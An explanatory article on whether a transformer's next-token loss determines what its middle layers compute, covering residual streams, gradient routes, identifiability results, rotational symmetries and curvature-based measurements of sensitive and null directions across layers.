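# Can the training objective explain what the deeper layers of a transformer compute?

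## What does a transformer's training loss measure, and where do the layers come in?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It computes these probabilities in a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Training starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the layers) and changes them a little at a time to reduce a score called the loss. The loss measures the quality of the final probabilities. It doesn't separately score the output of layer 10 or layer 30, but training shapes those layers too because it also changes their weights. To find out what the deeper layers compute, researchers can reason from the loss or examine the trained network directly. How much they can learn by reasoning from the loss depends on how the loss affects the layers.

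### One sentence through the network

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the text "The keys to the cabinet", which a writer continued with "are", each word can count as one token. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, works with vectors of 1,600 numbers and has 48 layers, according to *interpreting GPT* by the blogger nostalgebraist (2020).

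A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector. The model then keeps one vector at each of the five positions, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

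Write $h_{\ell,i}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $\ell$. The layer then makes two additions:

$$h_{\ell+1,i} = h_{\ell,i} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,i}) + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(h^{\mathrm{mid}}_{\ell,i}),$$

where $h^{\mathrm{mid}}_{\ell,i}$ is the stream with the attention output already in it. (Models also rescale the vector before each step, a detail the formula leaves out.)

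Only attention moves information between positions. To favour "are" over "is" after "cabinet", the model needs to use the fact that "keys" is plural, which the embedding of "cabinet" doesn't contain. An attention head at "cabinet" scores every position up to and including its own, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of transformed vectors from those positions. If the weight on "keys" is 0.8, most of what the head adds comes from that position. In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, no position receives information from positions to its right.

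The feed-forward part (FFN) works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. "Early", "middle" and "late" describe a layer's relative depth in the stack, and studies draw the boundaries in different places.

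### The loss for one token

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, and the model produced these logits after "cabinet":

| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Probability minus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | 3.0 | 0.710 | −0.290 |
| is | 1.5 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| was | 1.0 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| door | 0.0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The text went on with "are", so the loss at this position is $-\ln 0.710 \approx 0.34$. Had it gone on with "is", the same prediction would have cost 1.84. For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's whole vocabulary would pay about 10.8 at every position. The next-token loss is the average over all positions:

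$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_i).$$

Each term in the loss depends on a probability, which depends on the final vector at that position. $h_{20}$ does not appear in the formula, so the loss affects layer 20 only through the layers above it.

### How a middle layer gets its signal

The gradient of the loss with respect to some quantity is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each number in that quantity changes. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to their gradient. The gradient at the logits is the last column of the table (leaving aside the division by $n$). A step against it would raise the score for "are" and lower the other three scores, each in proportion to the probability that word wrongly received. Backpropagation through the unembedding turns this into a change to the final residual vector, towards the direction for "are"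 and away from the directions for the other three.

Below the top layer the chain rule takes over. Networks with a residual stream have a convenient property here, which *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) analysed for image networks: because each block only adds to its input, a signal can pass straight from any block to any other, forwards or backwards. *MDNet* (2017), a paper on medical image diagnosis, writes the gradient out in a form that carries over to a transformer if $h_\ell$ stands for the streams at all positions together and $F_m$ for everything layer $m$ adds:

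$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_\ell} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_L}\left(I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_\ell}\sum_{m=\ell}^{L-1} F_m(h_m)\right).$$

The identity term $I$ passes the output gradient to layer $\ell$ unchanged, no matter how many layers the network has. The sum accounts for what all the later layers compute from the state they receive.

Suppose the stream is a single number and the one layer above computes $F(h) = bh$. The sum is then $h + F(h) = (1+b)h$, so the gradient below that layer is $1+b$ times the gradient above it. With $b = 0.5$, the gradient grows by half. With $b = -1$, the layer's output cancels its input, and no gradient reaches anything beneath. The gradient a middle layer receives therefore depends on what the layers above it currently compute, and those layers also change during training.

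There is a second route, through later positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make it explicit by pretending for a moment that the model has a separate copy of its weights, $\theta_i$, at each position. Let $\ell_j$ be the expected loss at position $j$. The gradient of the total is then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

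For the five positions of "The keys to the cabinet", this gives fifteen terms. Five of them link a position's computation to the prediction made at that position. The other ten link it to a prediction made at a later position, and only attention can carry that signal back. Training therefore adjusts the computation at "keys" based on how well the model predicted "to" and also on how well it predicted "are", three positions later. This can lead the model to compute something at one position because later positions will use it, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. The final vector at "keys" can affect only the prediction made at "keys", because there is no attention layer above it.

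### Two meanings of "reconstruction"

Some transformers, such as BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), train on a masked-token objective, filling gaps in the text instead of predicting the next token. The training procedure picks 15% of the token positions at random. It replaces the token with a blank marker at 80% of those positions and with a random token at 10%, and leaves it unchanged at the other 10%. The loss is minus the log of the probability the model gives to the original token, at the chosen positions only. Attention runs in both directions, so for "The ___ to the cabinet are" the model can use "are", to the right of the blank, to infer a plural noun.

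People often call BERT's training objective a reconstruction objective. The name has some basis, since *Pre-Trained Models* (2021), a survey, classes BERT's training as "autoencoding", and an autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. But Devlin and colleagues pointed out that BERT predicts only the masked words rather than reconstructing the whole input. Either way, the loss is computed at the output, as it is in a decoder, and affects a middle layer only through the layers above it.

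Interpretability research uses the word "reconstruction" differently. Some of its tools make a simplified copy of an activation (the vector a model holds at some point inside). For example, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Reconstruction error measures how far the copy $\hat z$ lies from the original $z$, commonly as $\lVert z - \hat z\rVert^2$. Unlike the training loss, this error refers to a particular layer, but it evaluates the tool after the model has been trained and is not used to update the model's weights. The claim that "reconstruction loss says little about the middle layers" therefore means different things for BERT's pretraining and for a sparse autoencoder. From here on, "reconstruction error" refers only to the error in a tool's copy of an activation.

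### Terms for looking inside

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the field has no agreed definition of a feature. The term usually means a property of the input, such as "the subject is plural", that a layer represents, often as a direction in the residual stream. If $w$ is that direction, the dot product of $w$ with the residual stream at a given position gives the strength of the feature there.

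A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict such a property from a layer's activations. For example, they could collect the vectors at "cabinet" from thousands of sentences, half with plural subjects, and fit a classifier. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, not that the network uses it.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a layer, component or feature by ablating it, which means removing it and recording how the output changes. They can set its activation to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or swap in its value from a different input. Setting it to zero may put the network in a state that no real text would produce, in which case the output changes partly because the state is unusual and partly because the component is missing.

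The usual yardstick for the damage is the KL divergence between the output probabilities before the intervention, $p$, and after it, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree. If ablating the plural feature swapped the logits of "are" and "is" in the table above, it would be about 0.83. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

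The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's output step to a middle layer directly. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*,

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U,$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling step. The result is a ranking of vocabulary tokens for that layer. In one of nostalgebraist's examples GPT-2 reads "model with 175", and some of the layers favour "million" before the final output settles on a comma (the text in fact continued with "billion"). The lens gives sensible words for GPT-2 and, as Belrose and colleagues found, much less sensible ones for several other models.

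### What "explained by the objective" can mean

One ambition is to deduce what a layer must contain from the loss and the training text alone, before examining the network. This works in a case that Elhage and colleagues consider, a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. It cannot move information between positions, so it can at best approximate how often each token follows each other token. After "cabinet" it would favour whatever usually follows "cabinet", whether the sentence began with "key" or "keys". The loss and the text determine what the embedding and unembedding matrices must do together, but not the vectors in between, because inserting any invertible matrix after the embedding and its inverse before the unembedding leaves every prediction the same. The deduction doesn't fully hold in bigger models. They still have the direct path from embedding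 to unembedding, but Elhage and colleagues note that other parts of the network take over some of these word-pair statistics, and the direct path represents only what is left.

Someone might instead ask which training signal produced a given feature of the model. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, contrast this "developmental" question with the "teleological" question of what role a feature plays in the finished model. For any layer and position, they split the gradient exactly into three parts: a direct part, which passes through the state at that layer and position to the immediate next-token prediction; a pre-cached part, which passes through that state to later predictions; and a shared part, which never passes through it. The shared part exists because a layer applies the same weights at every position,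 so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at all the others.

The remaining option is measurement on a finished model. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, define a "loss-to-go" for each layer,

$$\mathcal{J}_\ell(X) = \phi(\Phi_{\ell\to L}(X)),$$

where $X$ is a candidate state at layer $\ell$, $\Phi_{\ell\to L}$ runs it through the remaining layers as they stand, and $\phi$ is the loss at one chosen position. Change the state slightly and see whether the loss moves. Along some directions the chosen prediction stays the same to first order; these are prediction-null directions. The method takes the trained weights as given, so it can show that a direction matters now without showing how it came to be there.

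These inquiries can give different answers about the same feature. Suppose a middle layer represents "plural" as a direction in the state at "keys". Measurements might show that this direction has almost no effect on the prediction of the very next token, since "to" follows "key" about as readily as "keys", but that it does affect the prediction after "cabinet". The training history might show that the feature developed mostly because of the pre-cached signal. Deduction from the text would establish only that a good predictor has to get the subject's number to "cabinet" somehow. The state at "keys" could carry an explicit plural direction, or attention could bring the word's identity to "cabinet", where a later layer would work out the number.

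That example is invented, but Rofin and colleagues report a real one in small transformers they trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so an optimal next-move predictor could ignore them. Linear probes can still recover the state of those squares, though less accurately than for the squares that matter. The direct signal for the irrelevant squares was indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared signals were positive.

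## Does a low loss determine what the middle layers compute?

A low loss does guarantee that every layer's states, taken over all positions, carry at least as much information about the next token as the output does. The remaining layers compute the output from those states alone, and a computation can't add information about the next token that its input lacked (the data-processing inequality).

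To put numbers on it, measure uncertainty in bits. A choice among 1,024 equally likely tokens has an entropy of 10 bits. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the next token $Y$. With $h_\ell$ again standing for the streams at all positions, and $L$ for the expected loss on new text in bits,

$$H(Y) - L \;\le\; I(Y;\text{output}) \;\le\; I(Y;h_\ell) \;\le\; I(Y;\text{input}).$$

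The left-hand inequality holds because the loss can't be smaller than the uncertainty that remains after seeing the output. The other two follow from the data-processing inequality. If the next-token entropy is 10 bits and the loss is 3 bits (about 2.08 in the natural-log units used earlier), every layer carries at least 7 bits about the next token. Those bits can be at any position, so at an early layer the state at "cabinet" needn't contain the plural if the state at "keys" still does.

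But the raw text already meets this bound, and so would the same text encoded with a reversible cipher. The inequality would hold whether a layer copied its input, scrambled it or partly computed the prediction.

Layers with random weights also keep all the information the input carries about $Y$. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a decoder two different prompts almost surely give different final states at the last token, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. Each state is a smooth function of the weights, so the weight settings that give two prompts the same state have zero volume, and gradient descent doesn't move the weights into that set. The proof requires smooth activation functions and excludes quantisation, but billions of comparisons on six real models also found no two prompts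 with the same state. Since the last state depends on the text only through the states at each layer below, those states also identify the text. So $I(Y;h_\ell)$ equals $I(Y;\text{input})$ at every depth, both before and after training.

Training, then, changes the form of the information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the distinction for recovering text: only one input fits a given set of states, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. The upper layers of a model have a similar problem, because they have a fixed number of steps left to turn the state into a prediction. A low loss therefore requires the information to be in a form that those steps can use. This requirement gets stricter towards the output, where fewer steps remain, but it allows many forms in the middle of the stack.

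### Three bits, two methods

The exclusive or (xor) of two bits is 1 when they differ. The parity of three bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and a network can compute it as (a xor b) xor c or as a xor (b xor c).

| a | b | c | a xor b | b xor c | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
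| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two networks give the same output on all eight inputs, so any loss computed from their outputs is also the same. Their intermediate values, a xor b and b xor c, differ on four of the eight, and if the inputs are equally likely, knowing one value gives no information about the other. Suppose both networks also keep a, b and c in the residual stream. Both then carry all the information about the input, but no linear probe on the network that computes b xor c could read a xor b correctly on all eight inputs. A third network might count the ones and check whether the total is odd, so its middle layer would hold a number from 0 to 3.

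The middle layers of trained transformers also depart from the method one would guess from the task. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studied two-layer transformers that learn to generate balanced brackets of several types. The textbook method uses a stack, which stores each opening bracket until its partner arrives. The paper shows that, given a minimal first layer, a transformer predicts optimally at any length if and only if its attention pattern meets a balance condition. The stack is only one way to predict well, and the attention patterns of trained models typically did not match it.

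### Rotating the residual stream

The coordinates of the residual stream are open to choice in a more thoroughgoing way. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a paper on compressing models, proved that anyone can rotate the stream of a suitable transformer without changing a single prediction. Take an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation or reflection, so $QQ^\top = I$) and replace the weights as follows:

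$$\tilde W_{\text{embd}} = W_{\text{embd}}Q,\quad \tilde W_{\text{in}}^{\ell} = Q^\top W_{\text{in}}^{\ell},\quad \tilde W_{\text{out}}^{\ell} = W_{\text{out}}^{\ell}Q,\quad \tilde W_{\text{head}} = Q^\top W_{\text{head}}.$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the matrices through which each attention or feed-forward block reads from the stream and writes to it, and $W_{\text{head}}$ is the unembedding. (Any biases a block adds to the stream rotate too.) The stream is now $xQ$ instead of $x$ everywhere, but each block multiplies it by $Q^\top W_{\text{in}}$, so $Q$ and $Q^\top$ cancel and the block computes what it did before.

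The condition concerns the rescaling step between blocks. Up to a constant factor, RMSNorm, a common version, divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Rotating (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which RMSNorm turns into (−0.8, 0.6), and this is (0.6, 0.8) rotated by 90 degrees. So rotating and rescaling can be done in either order. Models often multiply each coordinate by a learned scale afterwards, and those scales have to be moved into the next block's input matrix for the argument to work. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the all-ones direction and breaks the symmetry. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm one.

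This symmetry has limited significance, because the rotated model runs the same algorithm in other coordinates, whereas the parity networks run different algorithms. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles in the stream, and a linear probe works just as well after the same rotation. But the symmetry does mean that we can't deduce from predictions alone that coordinate 512 of layer 20 must stand for plural subjects.

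There are also networks with much less freedom. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) considers networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. For hidden layers of $n_1$ and $n_2$ neurons, it bounds from below the share of weight settings that the network's function identifies:

$$1 - n_2 2^{-n_1} - n_1 2^{-n_1 n_2}.$$

With ten neurons in each, that is about 99%. The network can be identified only up to trivial changes, such as swapping two neurons along with their connections. But the result requires knowing the exact function over a continuous range of inputs. Two parity networks that agree on the eight rows of the table could still differ at a = 0.5, and a loss computed on bits would be the same for both. Text is also made of discrete tokens, and a low loss on a sample of text is a much weaker condition than exact equality on every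 input.

### What the predictions fix at the last layer

For the final vector there are real theorems. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models in which the probability of token $y$ after text $x$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$. In a language model $f(x)$ is the vector just before the unembedding and $g(y)$ is the unembedding vector for $y$. The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is then linear in $f(x)$:

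$$\ln\frac{p(y_A\mid x)}{p(y_B\mid x)} = \big(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\big)^\top f(x).$$

If two models give identical probabilities, these ratios are identical, so each pair of tokens gives one linear equation relating the two models' final vectors. If each vector has $M$ numbers, $M$ independent equations are enough to solve for one vector in terms of the other. The solution is $f'(x) = Af(x)$, where the same invertible matrix $A$ works for every text. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement of enough independent differences the diversity condition. GPT-2 meets it easily because its vocabulary is many times larger than $M$. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses much the same algebra to recover a single model's final state from its output probabilities, up to a linear transformation.

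The theorem treats everything below the final vector as one function $f$ and doesn't constrain how a network computes it. Roeder and colleagues compared the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, scoring how well linear maps can align two sets of vectors. The models' last layers were much more alike than three earlier layers, which the paper labels "not necessarily identifiable". This fits the theory, but the models also differ in width and depth, which may also help explain why the earlier layers matched less well.

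Even at the last layer, the result depends on its assumptions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have vectors of different sizes. Equal predictions then fix only the part of the final vector that affects its dot products with the unembedding differences. For example, if the final vectors are three-dimensional but all the unembedding differences lie in a plane, the component perpendicular to that plane can vary in any way, even non-linearly, without changing any probability.

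Models with the same next-token distribution do share some structure. Suppose a linear function of one model's final state gives its answer to "Is the text written in English?". Marconato and colleagues showed that the same is true of every model with that next-token distribution, under conditions that keep the relevant directions inside the effective part of the vector. They also explained why trained models may never reach the exact equality of distributions that the theorem requires. A softmax gives some probability to every sequence, including those that never occur in real text, and a vector of fixed size may be unable to express the true distribution.

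Nearly equal predictions constrain the final vectors much less than exactly equal predictions do. Say two models both give "are" a probability of 0.999. One gives "is" 0.0009 and "door" 0.0001, and the other swaps those two numbers. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.002, but the log ratio of "is" to "door" is 2.2 in one model and −2.2 in the other, and the log ratios determine the final vector. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar final vectors. They built pairs of models whose final vectors form clusters in different arrangements, then lengthened the unembedding vectors so that each prediction became more confident. As the length went from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear similarity of the final vectors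 never rose above 0.001.

A corollary extends this to models with a loss arbitrarily close to zero, on data where each input has only one correct answer. Text doesn't in general have a single correct next token, but Nielsen and colleagues note that often only a few are plausible, which leaves the other log ratios loosely constrained.

The trained example from Nielsen and colleagues is less extreme than their construction. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, the other between automobiles and horses, and the linear similarity of their final vectors was 0.55. The KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1, so their predictions differed as well as their representations, despite the similar losses. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between distributions, based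 on how log probabilities vary. Closeness by this measure guarantees similar final representations. They describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem.

### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual interpretability tests would single out one account of how a network works when its weights are fixed and fully known. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons each so that the network was small enough to check every possibility. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still give every answer correctly when the rest of the network is deleted. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 536 different ways consistent with their activations.

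They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could represent each intermediate value. They tested each placement by changing those neurons and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. In total, 159 placements passed this test, with perfect scores for both algorithms.

Some of this is redundancy, since two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection count separately. But the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. This is the most hopeful finding for language models, since predicting text involves many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models, and argue that anyone who expects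 the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

### Does training narrow the choice?

The arguments so far concern which networks and explanations are possible. Training is more likely to produce some of these networks than others, because the architecture makes some computations easier, the text has its own structure, and gradient descent starts from random weights and moves in small, noisy steps. If these factors together always led to the same middle layers, it would hardly matter that other solutions exist.

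Robustness to noise in the weights is one mechanism that can limit which representations a network uses. A network that computes $w_2 w_1 x$ and has to return $x$ can do so perfectly with weights (1, 1) or (100, 0.01), although the hidden values differ by a factor of 100. Adding 0.01 to every weight puts the first network's output off by 2%, but roughly doubles the second's. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks and found that the same function can have different representations, and different functions can share the same representation. But networks that are robust to weight noise have much less freedom and must use representations specific to the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that the bias of stochastic gradient descent itself produces matching representations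 in deep linear networks. For realistic networks, it points to shared structure in the data as the likely source of matching representations.

The same review lists studies that found similar representations across random starts, widths and architectures. There are some clear cases in language models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that different models have strikingly similar input embeddings for numbers, and that probes for numbers trained on some layers of a model also work on others. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared small models trained from four random seeds and found the same large-scale organisation in each, though one part of it developed differently between seeds. In experiments by Nielsen and colleagues on synthetic data, wider networks ended up with more similar final representations, so size seems to increase the similarity.

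The broadest claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even across architectures and between images and text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the usual similarity scores need correcting because the score expected by chance depends on a network's width, and searching many layers for the best match inflates the result. After correction, most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared, but the similarity between local neighbourhoods remained. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), models become more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between those items.

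There is also evidence that the middle layers don't converge across training runs. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared runs that differed only in their random seed. Their layer-5 representations looked markedly different early in pretraining and stayed different to the end. The comparison is a qualitative illustration using pictures, so it doesn't measure how large the differences are, but it does show that the shared objective, data and architecture did not determine what layer 5 would look like.

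So the reply has some force, but it changes the explanation. If middle layers resemble each other because of the data, the architecture and the path of gradient descent, then the objective is one cause among several, and we can infer little from the value of the loss about which solution training found. The kind of similarity also matters. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained a model from three seeds and found that the pattern of which layers resemble which others was nearly the same each time, with correlations above 0.99. That pattern compares layers within each network, so two networks could share it and still represent different things.

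A direct comparison between networks can also mislead. Centred kernel alignment, a common score from 0 to 1, measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. The two parity networks, each with a, b, c and its own intermediate value in the stream, score 0.75. If both networks store a, b and c at twice the size of the intermediate value, the score rises to 0.98, although one network still computes a xor b and the other b xor c. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the intermediate value inside each network and observe the effect on the output.

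## Which parts of a layer's state affect the loss, and does this change with depth?

The loss-to-go of a state is the loss that the remaining layers would produce from it. We could find the directions that affect this loss at layer 20 by changing the state slightly in each one, but Llama-3-8B keeps 4,096 numbers at each position, so a text of 512 tokens would have about two million numbers to change. Mudarisov and colleagues derived a matrix that covers all small changes at once. They can compute it at any layer, so it can also be used to test whether the loss constrains layers less as depth increases.

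### From good states to a curvature

Choose one text and one position $t$ in it, and let $X$ be the residual streams at layer $\ell$ for all positions up to $t$. The states with a small loss-to-go $\mathcal{J}_\ell(X)$ at position $t$ form the low-loss set:

$$\mathcal{A}^{\ell}_{\varepsilon} = \{X : \mathcal{J}_\ell(X) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, these are all the states from which the network would give the correct token a probability of about 0.61 or more, including states that no text produces. A state is in layer 20's set exactly when layer 20 turns it into a state in layer 21's set. The condition at the output therefore determines a set at every layer below it, and this is how a loss on the output alone constrains a middle layer.

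Nobody can map such a set in two million dimensions, so Mudarisov and colleagues describe its shape near $X^*$, the state the network actually reaches. They need two matrices for this. The Jacobian $J$ (unrelated to the loss-to-go, despite the letter) lists how fast each logit changes as each number in $X$ changes. They first subtract the average logit, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the softmax. The Fisher matrix $F$ converts changes in the logits into changes in the prediction:

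$$F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top,$$

where $p$ is the vector of output probabilities and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has those probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A token with probability 0.5 has a diagonal entry of 0.25, and a token with probability 0.001 has an entry of about 0.001, so a small change in a logit matters mostly for tokens that are real candidates. Together they give the pullback Fisher operator,

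$$K_\ell = J^\top F J, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\delta) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top K_\ell\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small step away from $X^*$ and $p_\delta$ is the prediction after the step.

The eigenvectors of $K_\ell$ are perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature $\lambda$. A step of length $a$ along one of them changes the prediction by about $\tfrac12\lambda a^2$ in KL divergence. If we allow a KL divergence of 0.02, the step can have length 0.2 where the curvature is 1, and length 20 where it is 0.0001. The set of states near $X^*$ with nearly the same prediction is therefore a tube, thin in a few directions and very long in the others. A direction $\delta$ is prediction-null if $J\delta = 0$.

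### A state with two numbers

Suppose the state is just $(h_1, h_2)$ and the remaining layers turn it into two logits, $(2h_1, 0)$. At $h_1 = 0$ both tokens have probability 0.5, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad F = \begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.25\\-0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix},\quad K = J^\top F J = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The curvature is 1 along $h_1$ and 0 along $h_2$. A step of 0.2 along $h_1$ therefore produces a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$ nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), while a step of any length along $h_2$ produces none.

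If the first token is the correct one, a step along $h_1$ also lowers the ordinary loss. We can estimate that change from the slope of the loss, which is −1 here, plus the curvature:

| Step along $h_1$ | KL, estimated | KL, actual | Loss change, estimated | Loss change, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.020 | −0.180 | −0.180 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.434 | −0.500 | −0.566 |
| 2 | 2.000 | 1.325 | 0.000 | −0.675 |

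The estimates are good for the small step and poor for the large one. For the small step, the slope contributes −0.20 to the change in loss and the curvature only +0.02. If the second token had been correct, the same step would have raised the loss by 0.22. If each token follows half the time, the slopes cancel and the average change is the 0.02 from the curvature, which is the KL divergence.

Real models behave similarly on any single token. Mudarisov and colleagues added random steps to intermediate states and compared the change in next-token cross-entropy with three estimates: slope alone, curvature alone and their sum. Slope alone did nearly as well as the sum, and curvature alone did much worse. They then replaced the correct token with the model's own undisturbed prediction as the target, which makes the slope zero, and curvature became a strong predictor at moderate step sizes. (Smaller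 steps changed the output too little to measure well.) So $K_\ell$ measures how much a step changes the prediction, and we need the slope to know whether the change is an improvement.

The theorem relates $K_\ell$ to the curvature of the ordinary loss, with an error of at most $M_\ell\sqrt{2\varepsilon_*}$, where $\varepsilon_*$ is the loss at $X^*$ and $M_\ell$ bounds the curvature of the remaining layers. This guarantee is useful only when the loss is low. The square root bounds the distance between the predicted distribution and one with all its probability on the correct token. That distance can never exceed about 1.41, but for a token with a loss of 2, the square root is 2.

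### Sensitive and null directions in ten models

Mudarisov and colleagues measured $K_\ell$ in ten open decoders with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi, OLMo and SmolLM2 families. They used held-out text from WikiText, OpenWebText and FineWeb, typically 32 sequences of 512 tokens from each dataset, and picked target positions in the second half of each sequence. Automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by $J$, then $F$, then $J^\top$, so they never had to write out $K_\ell$ in full.

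At each layer they took the directions of highest curvature as the sensitive subspace and everything perpendicular to it as the null subspace. They then made steps of equal length in both and measured the KL divergence at the output. Steps in the sensitive subspace increased the KL divergence by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer, and the gap typically widened towards the output. Some gap was expected because they chose the sensitive directions for their calculated effect, but its size and its growth with depth are informative.

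To count the sensitive directions, they used an effective rank,

$$r_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Four equal curvatures give an effective rank of 4, while curvatures of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.6. The effective rank grew gradually with depth, mainly in the middle and later layers, but stayed far below the width of the residual stream. For a given text, $F$ is the same at every layer, so this growth must come from $J$, that is, from the remaining layers.

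Some directions are null simply because the state has more dimensions than the final vector. A middle layer affects one prediction only through the final vector at position $t$, which has as many numbers as the stream is wide. The state at 512 positions has 512 times as many, so at least 511 out of every 512 independent directions are null to first order, whatever the network has learned. This count doesn't explain an effective rank far below the width of a single position, but a confident prediction also lowers the rank. If only two tokens have non-negligible probability, $F$ has an effective rank of about one.

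The same matrix can show which positions matter. Mudarisov and colleagues score each position by adding up the curvature belonging to its part of the state. The score is zero for any position whose state can no longer reach the target through attention. They tested the score by dropping the lowest-scoring 5% to 30% of the updates that layers make at individual positions. This did far less harm than dropping updates at random, but it was only slightly better than ranking positions by attention.

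### Does the curvature predict larger interventions?

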